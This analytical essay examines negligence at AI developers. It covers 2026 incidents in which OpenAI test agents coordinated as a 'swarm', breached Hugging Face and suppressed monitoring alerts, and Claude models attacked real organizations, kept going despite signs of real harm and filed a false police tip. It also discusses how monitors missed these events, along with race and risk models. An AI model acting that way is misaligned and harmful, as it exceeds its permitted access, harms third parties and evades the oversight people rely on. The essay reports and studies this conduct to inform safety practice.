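| July 5 | A second alert, and evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and resumed testing on July 7 |
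| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests, and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

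### What OpenAI could have foreseen

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack "an absolutely wild incident". But people only need to foresee the general kind of harm to take precautions, even if they can't predict the details. A careful safety team might not have predicted in May that hundreds of agents would divide up the work of attacking an outside company. OpenAI was, however, asking models to break into software with some safeguards off, and by the end of May a team there had seen an agent on the internet when it should not have been. When testing resumed on July 7, people at OpenAI knew enough between them to see that agents might get out again and do damage.

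But they may not have put this knowledge together. OpenAI says that when the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents dealt with the July 5 alert, they did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The June 27 responders did know about the board. This looks a lot like the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA, although it developed over weeks instead of years.

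The simplest precaution was to stop the test on June 27, which would have delayed OpenAI somewhat. Another was to use monitoring software it already had. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that models write down as they work, and they covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI later found that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That finding is probably a little optimistic, because it assumes the monitoring OpenAI had by late August, which the company had improved using hindsight from its investigation. But the agents were openly describing themselves as a "swarm", so a weaker monitor might have caught them too.

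OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter account, it writes that they "should have", which is close to an admission of negligence.

By the four questions, negligence seems the right description. The harm was foreseeable by July at the latest, and OpenAI left out precautions that were available and fairly easy to take. Nothing public suggests that anyone accepted an attack on another company in order to finish a test. Whether anyone was reckless depends on what the on-call staff understood on June 27 and what the people who restarted the tests had heard from them. METR's findings help little here, because its investigators looked mostly at July 7 to July 13 and OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit. Their account of what the agents did is independent, but the only account of what OpenAI's staff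 did comes from OpenAI.

### California's allegations

State officials soon suspected something worse than a mistake. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that in August a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI and Alabama opened an investigation. The Iowa Attorney General announced the coalition's complaint about OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe, a phrase that could cover anything from honest error to indifference.

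California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and carried on despite having evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

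If California can prove that last allegation, OpenAI was reckless. But elsewhere the state alleges only that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs. It would be reckless to ignore a sign it had understood, but negligent at most to miss one. California may never have to choose between the two, because it is suing partly under the same unfair competition law as the nonprofits, and that law does not require proof of intent. The state also alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance.

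California also claims that OpenAI has admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each incident was, and the undisclosed ones might be minor. If several were as bad as those OpenAI disclosed, the failure to disclose them would be much stronger evidence of indifference than the Hugging Face breach, because a company chooses what to publish.

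OpenAI disputes this picture. A spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said the company takes misalignment seriously and has dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office. The state says OpenAI has stonewalled its investigation and answered subpoenas mostly with public blog posts and redacted messages. A judge could settle the dispute over its cooperation fairly easily by looking at what OpenAI handed over.

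Boone reports that California's evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Prosecutors can hardly be expected to ignore such admissions, but using them as evidence may make other companies less willing to disclose similar problems.

### Anthropic's connected tests

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the review on July 23, found signs of trouble and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, out of 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January.

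The instructions for each test told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In fact the machines were online, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Another published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour.

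Anthropic could have foreseen this more easily than OpenAI could have foreseen its breach. Anthropic only had to consider that a test environment might have an unintended connection, not that agents might work together. The missing precaution was also easy to take. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

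Anthropic's chief executive had accused others of negligence in January, and negligence also seems a better description of Anthropic's own mistake than honest error. The company was giving a contractor powerful models, with some safeguards off and instructions to break into things, and the mistake went unnoticed for months. No evidence suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the connection, and a defender could argue that each company reasonably relied on the other to have checked.

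Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, while OpenAI took about a week to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face. OpenAI still looks worse if the companies are judged by what they knew, since its staff received several alerts and did not permanently stop the tests. Anthropic received no alerts because nobody was watching closely enough. Judging companies this way is awkward because one that barely looks for problems will have fewer warnings to ignore, so it may seem less reckless than one that looks and responds badly.

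Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it attacked was part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Researchers had rerun parts of the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model wrote that it might be doing real harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

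Anthropic now thinks its models interpreted evidence in ways that favored finishing the task, and were willing to do harm in the process. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic says its checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe.

The incidents had at least two causes, and Anthropic may bear a different kind of fault for each. Leaving the tests online was a basic lapse. Failing to detect the models' recklessness might have been an honest error, since nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave in every situation. TechSpot reports that Anthropic has acknowledged both causes, blaming a "failure of operational security" and saying that its models are not "perfectly aligned". If the machines had been offline, the misaligned models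 would have attacked only a simulation. But a company that took its tests offline and did nothing about the models' behavior would be relying on never making such a mistake again.

### A false tip to the police

On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers a wider range of incidents. During tests and ordinary work inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

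In July, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, so it probably wasted little of anyone's time. Fortune and The Business Times reported the incident in October and quoted the police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The delay is harder to excuse than the tip. Even a careful company might not foresee every form that a model with web access could fill in. But Anthropic could foresee that such a model would sometimes do something harmful, and that somebody would need to find out quickly. In its defense, the company produces far more records than people can read. Its search for further break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts, and software had to select 9.2 million of them for closer review. Still, if a company cannot review within a few days what its models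 do on other people's websites, it can reduce the number of models it allows to use those sites. Anthropic did this in October, more than two months after it had learned that its models could attack real systems during tests.

### What METR found at both companies

In October 2026 METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal AI agents. According to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its most advanced models.

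METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

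METR's agreement that the risk was low is weaker evidence of Anthropic's care than the word "low" suggests, because a careless company with the same models might have posed a similarly low risk. As models improve, the main reason for METR's agreement will disappear, and Anthropic will need much better evidence that its precautions work. To its credit, Anthropic did not veto this criticism.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

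On the day of Anthropic's October report, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

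The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right. The researchers might have shared something the rules did not allow, and OpenAI might have punished them more severely because of what they shared or whom they shared it with. To judge this, an outsider would need to see the messages and the policy, and know how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the policy. Without that information, the dismissals are weak evidence that OpenAI is indifferent to safety.

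The firings could still make a future accident more likely. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June, but the right people did not hear about them, so the company badly needs employees who will repeat a warning until somebody listens. If employees think they could be fired for being too persistent, some will keep quiet, whatever OpenAI's real reason for the firings was. After OceanGate fired David Lochridge, it had one fewer person to interpret the loud bang from *Titan*'s hull.

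### Ratings and weakened promises

Independent raters do not think highly of any AI company's safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the leading developers. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI and Meta got a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

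The index's grades came out before the incidents of 2026, and they partly measure how much a company publishes. Anthropic ranked first only weeks before the first known break-in during its hacking tests. The experts could not have found a faulty connection in a contractor's test environment by reading policies. The index is more useful for comparing what companies promise than for checking whether they keep those promises.

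Some developers have weakened their safety promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety plan to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. The conditions included announcing the change and first concluding that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to hold back models unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead.

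Both changes look more like drift than learning by Barkett and colleagues' test, since each company pointed to its competitors. But people who drift don't usually notice it, and these companies announced the change and gave a reason. Their conduct is closer to a deliberate decision to accept more risk than they once thought acceptable. Whether this was reckless depends largely on whether the "if we don't, someone else will" defense holds in their case.

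Anthropic's new policy also added a commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. METR could criticize the July report partly because Anthropic had made that commitment. Anthropic's old promise to stop would probably have been worth more than the commitment to report, but only if the company would have kept it.

### Evidence of care

Both companies also did things that an indifferent company would probably have avoided. The best example is Anthropic's search for break-ins. By July 30 it had reached two of the three victims it then knew about, and neither had noticed anything. If Anthropic had fixed the connection and said nothing, there was a good chance that nobody would have found out, but it told the victims and the public within a week of starting the search. It kept looking, found another case, and in September replaced its first explanation with one that made its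 models look worse.

OpenAI had less choice about disclosure. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and the FBI had heard about it before OpenAI noticed, so keeping quiet would have been dangerous. But OpenAI did not have to let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. It gave METR about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and twice invited the investigators back to address gaps they had complained about. METR described the company as "very forthcoming". It took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

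METR's researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting them to investigate. They admit that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their findings about the agents are probably trustworthy, and their praise for OpenAI less so.

OpenAI also slowed down. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now requires staff to pause an activity after a very serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the responders on June 27 might well have had to stop the test. The pause delayed OpenAI in a race it wants to win, so it is better evidence of concern than any statement. State attorneys general were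 already pressing the company by then, so we cannot tell how much of this it would have done unprompted.

Anthropic says it has improved its monitoring and set requirements for contractors who test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It also agreed to an eight-week investigation by METR, which both sides can agree to extend, and will let employees share confidential information with the investigators.

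Nearly all of this diligence came after the harm. It still has value, since studying failures is one of the habits of high-reliability organizations, and Anthropic looked for its own failures because of a rival's. A negligent company can become diligent within months. The risk of catastrophe depends on whether it does so before the next failure, and whether that failure is small enough to learn from.

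### When several companies fail in the same way

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company by pointing out that every major lab has this problem. If four companies with different leaders and reputations all failed, the problem may simply be hard.

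At least one organization outside the industry has also underestimated these models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions on real systems. The institute exists to improve safety and has no product to release, so commercial pressure alone doesn't explain why testers underestimated these models.

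Monitoring is also harder than OpenAI's account might suggest. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, they missed the worst one because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the incident as a simulation. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, did catch this behavior. So a company could have diligently installed monitors in January and still failed because it chose the wrong kind.

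A common mistake can still be negligent. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, writing that an entire industry may lag behind in adopting new devices. The precautions missing at the AI companies were just as simple. They needed to check that a machine meant to be offline was offline, watch a dangerous test while it ran, and stop when an alarm went off.

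The companies probably left out these precautions partly because they all assumed that testing was low-risk. Anthropic writes that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". Developers had put their strongest safeguards on the models they sold and weaker ones on the models they were still testing, even though nobody yet knew what the models being tested could do. This made sense when a model that escaped from a test could do very little, but the companies did not revise the assumption in time as models improved.

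AI companies hire one another's researchers and use many of the same tests, so one bad habit can spread to all of them. Failures at four companies are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the companies had made their mistakes independently. The known cases also come from companies that searched for incidents and reported them. A developer that has reported no break-ins may have had none, or it may not have searched its records. As a result, counting incidents could make the companies that search hardest look the most careless.

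The shared failure is also a reason to judge later failures more strictly. Before July 2026, a developer could say with some justification that nobody had seen a model attack an outside company during a test. After OpenAI published its account, every developer had a detailed description of the danger and of several precautions against it. A company that now leaves a powerful model unmonitored during a hacking test would struggle to call the result an honest error.

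## How the estimated risk changes when carelessness is modelled

The incidents of 2026 don't show how much carelessness adds to the risk of a catastrophe. A simple formula can at least show what the answer depends on. If q is the probability that a developer is careless, then

total risk = q × (risk if careless) + (1 − q) × (risk if careful)

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that care can do little to reduce the risk might put it at 90 percent with a careful developer and 99 percent with a careless one. If there is a 20 percent chance that the developer is careless, the total risk is 91.8 percent, less than two percentage points above the risk with a careful developer. A more hopeful person might choose 5 percent and 60 percent. With the same 20 percent chance of carelessness, the total is 16 percent, more than three times the risk with a careful developer, and three-quarters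 of it comes from the chance that the developer is careless.

How much care lowers the total risk depends on the gap between the risk with carelessness and the risk without it. Cutting the chance of carelessness from 20 to 10 percent lowers the total by 0.9 points for the pessimist and 5.5 points for the optimist. Greenblatt's estimates for the best and worst plans are 68 points apart, though time and politics explain part of that difference.

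Few people can be sure which pair of numbers is closer to the truth. Someone who thinks each pair is equally likely to be right should put the risk at 47.5 percent with a careful developer and 79.5 percent with a careless one, a gap of 32 points. So carelessness makes a large difference to a person's estimate unless they are very confident that care is useless. Even on the pessimist's numbers, a careful developer raises humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to 10 percent.

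### Four safeguards and one careless organization

The gap between 5 and 60 percent was only an assumption, but the way safeguards fail helps explain why a gap might be large. Suppose a developer has four safeguards: a test before release, a monitor, limits on what the system can reach, and a way to switch it off. A catastrophe happens only if all four fail. If each fails 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four fail once in 10,000 times.

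Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the organization is careless, and that each safeguard in a careless organization fails 60 percent of the time. The chance that all four fail is

0.2 × 0.6⁴ + 0.8 × 0.1⁴ = 0.02592 + 0.00008 = 0.026

With carelessness included, the chance that all four safeguards fail together is 2.6 percent, or 260 times the original figure. Part of the increase comes from worse safeguards. Across careful and careless organizations, a safeguard now fails 20 percent of the time on average. If four such safeguards failed independently, they would all fail together 0.16 percent of the time, 16 times the original figure. The remaining factor of about 16 arises because the failures tend to happen in the same organization. Carelessness is acting as what engineers call a common cause, a single fault that makes several safeguards fail together.

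We get the same 2.6 percent by following the failures one at a time. The first safeguard has a 20 percent chance of failing. If it fails, the organization is probably careless, so the second has a 40 percent chance of failing too. With each further failure the chance rises, to 55 percent for the third safeguard and 59 percent for the fourth, and multiplying the four numbers gives 2.6 percent. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025), a Stanford engineer who has studied risk in spacecraft, oil platforms and hospitals, bases her treatment of such problems on the same rule, that the chance of two events both happening is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. She says backup systems should fail as independently as possible and that analysts should include any connection between them.

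In the example, careless organizations account for 99.7 percent of the cases in which every safeguard fails, so making careful organizations better would barely reduce the total risk. Adding a fifth safeguard would cut the risk by 90 percent if failures were independent. With carelessness as a common cause, the risk falls only from 2.6 to 1.6 percent, because a careless organization would probably neglect the fifth safeguard too.

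The result depends heavily on the inputs. If safeguards in a careless organization failed 30 percent of the time instead of 60, the risk would be 17 times the original figure instead of 260 times. But with the 60 percent failure rate, even a 1 percent chance that the organization is careless would still make the risk 14 times the original figure.

The factor of 260 is also misleading because it holds only if the safeguards in a careful organization never share a cause of failure. A very capable AI that hid its intentions might defeat all four, however well built. If there is a 2 percent chance of such an AI, the risk with a careful developer is about 2 percent, and a 20 percent chance of carelessness raises the total to about 4.5 percent. Carelessness still adds roughly 2.5 percentage points, but it only a little more than doubles the risk. The number of points it adds is therefore a better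 guide to its importance than the factor by which it multiplies the risk.

Real organizations have mistakenly treated connected failures as separate. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) reviewed software that NASA was developing to calculate the shuttle's risk. The software treated possible accidents as independent even when they had events in common, and did not deal properly with common causes. An earlier study of the shuttle's heat shield had already found an important connection between the fuel tank and the protective tiles, which different NASA centers managed. Insulation from the tank could break off and hit the tiles. Foam from the tank later destroyed *Columbia*, though it hit a different part of the heat shield.

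### More than one developer

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is careless. If each of five developers has an independent 20 percent chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). With ten developers, it is 89 percent.

This calculation assumes that each company's carelessness is independent of the others', which is doubtful after four companies made similar mistakes with their tests. At the opposite extreme, where all five are always careful or careless together, the chance of having at least one careless developer would fall to 20 percent, but the chance that all five were careless would rise from about 1 in 3,000 to 20 percent.

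Shared carelessness can lower the total risk. If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, concentrating the careless companies in fewer possible scenarios makes the remaining scenarios safer. Suppose there are five companies, each with a 20 percent chance of being careless, and each has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if careful and a 60 percent chance if careless. The total risk is 58 percent when their carelessness is independent and 38 percent when they are all careful or careless together. But Karnofsky hopes that the AI systems of responsible companies could stop dangerous ones built elsewhere. That requires at least one responsible company, and shared carelessness makes it much more likely that there is none.

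The independence assumption also leaves out the effect of who finishes first. If the five developers are equally likely to build the first very powerful system, there is a 20 percent chance that its builder is careless. But skipping precautions saves time, and if a careless company always beats the careful ones, that chance rises to 67 percent. With the same risks of 5 and 60 percent as before, the risk from the first system rises from 16 to 42 percent, although no company has become more careless.

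Something similar could happen among companies that are all trying to be careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. The company that most underestimates the danger will then tend to release its system first.

The calculations so far also assume that carelessness is a fixed trait, so a new competitor does not change how the others behave. Models of AI races do not make this assumption.

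### Racing to the precipice

In the best-known of these models, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, builds the AI. The AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

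A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, so a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions when μ is low.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all n teams have chosen the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's winning, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases its chance of causing a disaster rises by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). No team can then do better by changing its own safety level, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

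Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability (x) and for teams that know every team's capability. In the second case, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the next most capable team (Δ).

| What teams know | Safety of the winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
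| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) |

These risk formulas apply when μ is below en, en − e + 1 and e respectively. Above those values the winner sometimes or always chooses complete safety, and the risk is zero in the first case and follows longer formulas in the other two. Setting μ at 2 gives these results:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only their own known | Everyone's known |
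|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals and more enmity both make the teams less careful, and so, surprisingly, does more information. A team that knows it is weak will take large risks, because it has little chance otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to skimp on safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find some exceptions. Extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters enough and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take large risks. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

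These teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, so they are reckless or indifferent, not negligent. The model is still useful for thinking about negligence, because a company under pressure may also stop looking for dangers. It suggests that the chance of carelessness in the earlier calculations should rise as more companies join the race. The model's weakest assumption may be that each team chooses once and never learns how its rivals respond. High enmity is also an extreme assumption, since at e = 1 a company's leaders would consider a rival's safe success no better than a disaster that might kill them.

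### Later race models

In a later model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), developers build a powerful AI over many steps and choose at each one whether to act safely. Acting safely takes extra resources, while acting unsafely is faster but risks a disaster that affects only that developer. A developer that acts safely half the time faces half the risk of one that never does.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar game on people. Players in pairs chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Unsafe moves increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

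Players were not significantly more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, though the researchers had expected them to be. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous move. In the fullest analyses, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would make an unsafe move next. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker.

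If companies behave as the players did, one company's carelessness makes the others more likely to be careless, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives the wrong answer. But the researchers found this pattern only after their planned tests had failed, so someone should try to replicate it. The players were also risking their own winnings, while an AI company could put everyone in danger.

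Competitors who can watch one another might also hold back together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research improves at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a growing chance of a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is moderate, they may race or hold back, and if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

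In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival finds out. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so a team cannot reward a rival for holding back. AI companies make many choices over several years, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. However, learning that a rival is close behind could still frighten a company into hurrying.

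The two firms also know how dangerous their work is. Negligence could cause the same race as indifference, because a company that never measured the danger might wrongly believe it was in the low-danger case and race, when it would have held back had it known the truth.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition adds to the risk. In the model, three companies are developing AI that first automates programming and eventually surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this progression takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If they follow a common rule chosen to give them the best joint result, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent. The companies hurry partly because each wants the commercial prize, and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. Gan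 finds that the prize explains about 65 percent of the difference in risk, or 44 percent in a version of the model where racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

A company that slows down alone lowers the risk much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down less than it does. If companies keep racing, requiring each to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the risk from 75 percent but still leaves it at about 54 percent.

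The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI. Gan chose how strongly companies respond to the prize so that they would race at the speed the scenario assumes. The model therefore shows what might explain such a race, but it is not evidence that one is happening.

### NASA's estimates

People who calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe will often need information from the companies that create the risk. NASA's experience with the space shuttle shows how unreliable such information can be. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on *Challenger*, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA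 could have expected to lose only one shuttle in almost 300 years of daily launches.

Based on past flights, the risk appeared much higher. Of nearly 2,900 flights by solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's boosters, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair estimate for a mature design, and that extra care might reduce the risk to less than 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people, and that for a crewed spacecraft the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

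NASA also narrowed its definition of failure. Some turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines had cracked. America's aviation regulator would have counted each crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only blades that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

In early attempts to calculate the shuttle's risk properly, NASA required outside analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data, according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon. The experts had put the chance of a booster failing at 1 in 100,000 per flight without a formal analysis. The analysts then calculated a total risk of one in several thousand. A later study found that near misses before *Challenger* could have pointed to a much higher risk.

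Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in the loss of the vehicle, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate was fairly close, while the managers' was too low by a factor of more than 1,000. A careless organization may therefore be both more dangerous than a careful one and worse at estimating its own danger. Using its figures in the formulas above would then underestimate the risk when it is highest.

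### How much management adds to the risk

Even a good calculation would have missed much of the space shuttle's risk. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded study, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) compared the risk that analysts could have calculated before a flight with the risk estimated in hindsight. Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis could have found. In hindsight, analysts put the risk of the first shuttle flight at 1 in 12.

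Benjamin and colleagues used the histories of several rockets to suggest how much hidden risk the planners of a new system should allow for.

| Conditions | Main example | Total risk compared with calculated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, familiar technology | Delta | About 2 times |
| Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety | Atlas | About 3 times |
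| Significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, new technology | Space shuttle | About 5 times |
| Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, new technology | Molniya and Soyuz | Up to 10 times |

They also estimate that if managers had put safety first, the shuttle's true risk would have been about three times the calculated risk instead of five. This roughly separates carelessness from honest error. Of every five units of risk, an analyst could have calculated one, two would have stayed hidden even with better priorities, and two came from how NASA managed the program. On these figures, better management would have removed 40 percent of the risk, a large share but less than half.

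The estimate of three is a judgment about a hypothetical shuttle program, and the table is based on a few rockets. Other industries show gaps of a similar size. For example, reactor cores have melted about four times as often as an influential American study predicted in 1975.

Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, present a more detailed way to include management in such calculations. They argue that traditional risk analysis concentrates on the machinery and leaves out why people make mistakes. SAM stands for system, actions and management. An analyst first works out how the system could fail, then which operator actions would make each failure more or less likely, and finally how managers influence those actions through hiring, training, budgets and deadlines. For example, if a tanker loses power near rocks, whether it runs aground may depend on the crew's skill and the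 quality of earlier maintenance, and managers influence both.

In the 1990s, Paté-Cornell and her colleagues used this approach to study patients under anesthesia, about 1 in 10,000 of whom died or suffered brain damage. The study found that ordinary distraction and incompetence among anesthetists caused much more of the risk than the drug and alcohol abuse that worried hospitals. Retesting anesthetists during their careers would reduce the risk by 23 to 29 percent, regular practice on simulators by 16 percent, better supervision of trainees by 14 percent, and shorter hours by 6 percent. If these effects multiplied, the four measures together would roughly halve the risk.

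The anesthesia study suggests that dramatic misconduct can distract people from routine carelessness that does more harm. The factor of 260 in the earlier example also looks too high for most organizations, because it implies that better management removes more than 99 percent of the risk, and in these studies it removes perhaps 40 or 50 percent. But an operating room has no equivalent of four separate safeguards that must all fail, and nobody has measured how often AI companies neglect several safeguards at once.

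In 1990 Paté-Cornell found that better checking of the designs for offshore oil platforms could make the platforms much more reliable, at about a hundredth of the cost of achieving the same improvement by adding steel. Cheap improvements like this are a sign that an organization has been leaving out reasonable precautions.

### Guesses and early failures

For all these calculations, someone must decide which organizations are careless. *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, an appendix to a National Research Council report, warns that some decisions are clearly mistakes but others are borderline. If an oil platform collapses in a once-in-500-years wave, its designers may have been unlucky or may have left too small a safety margin. Any figure for the effect of human error is therefore partly arbitrary, including the 20 percent chance of carelessness in the examples above.

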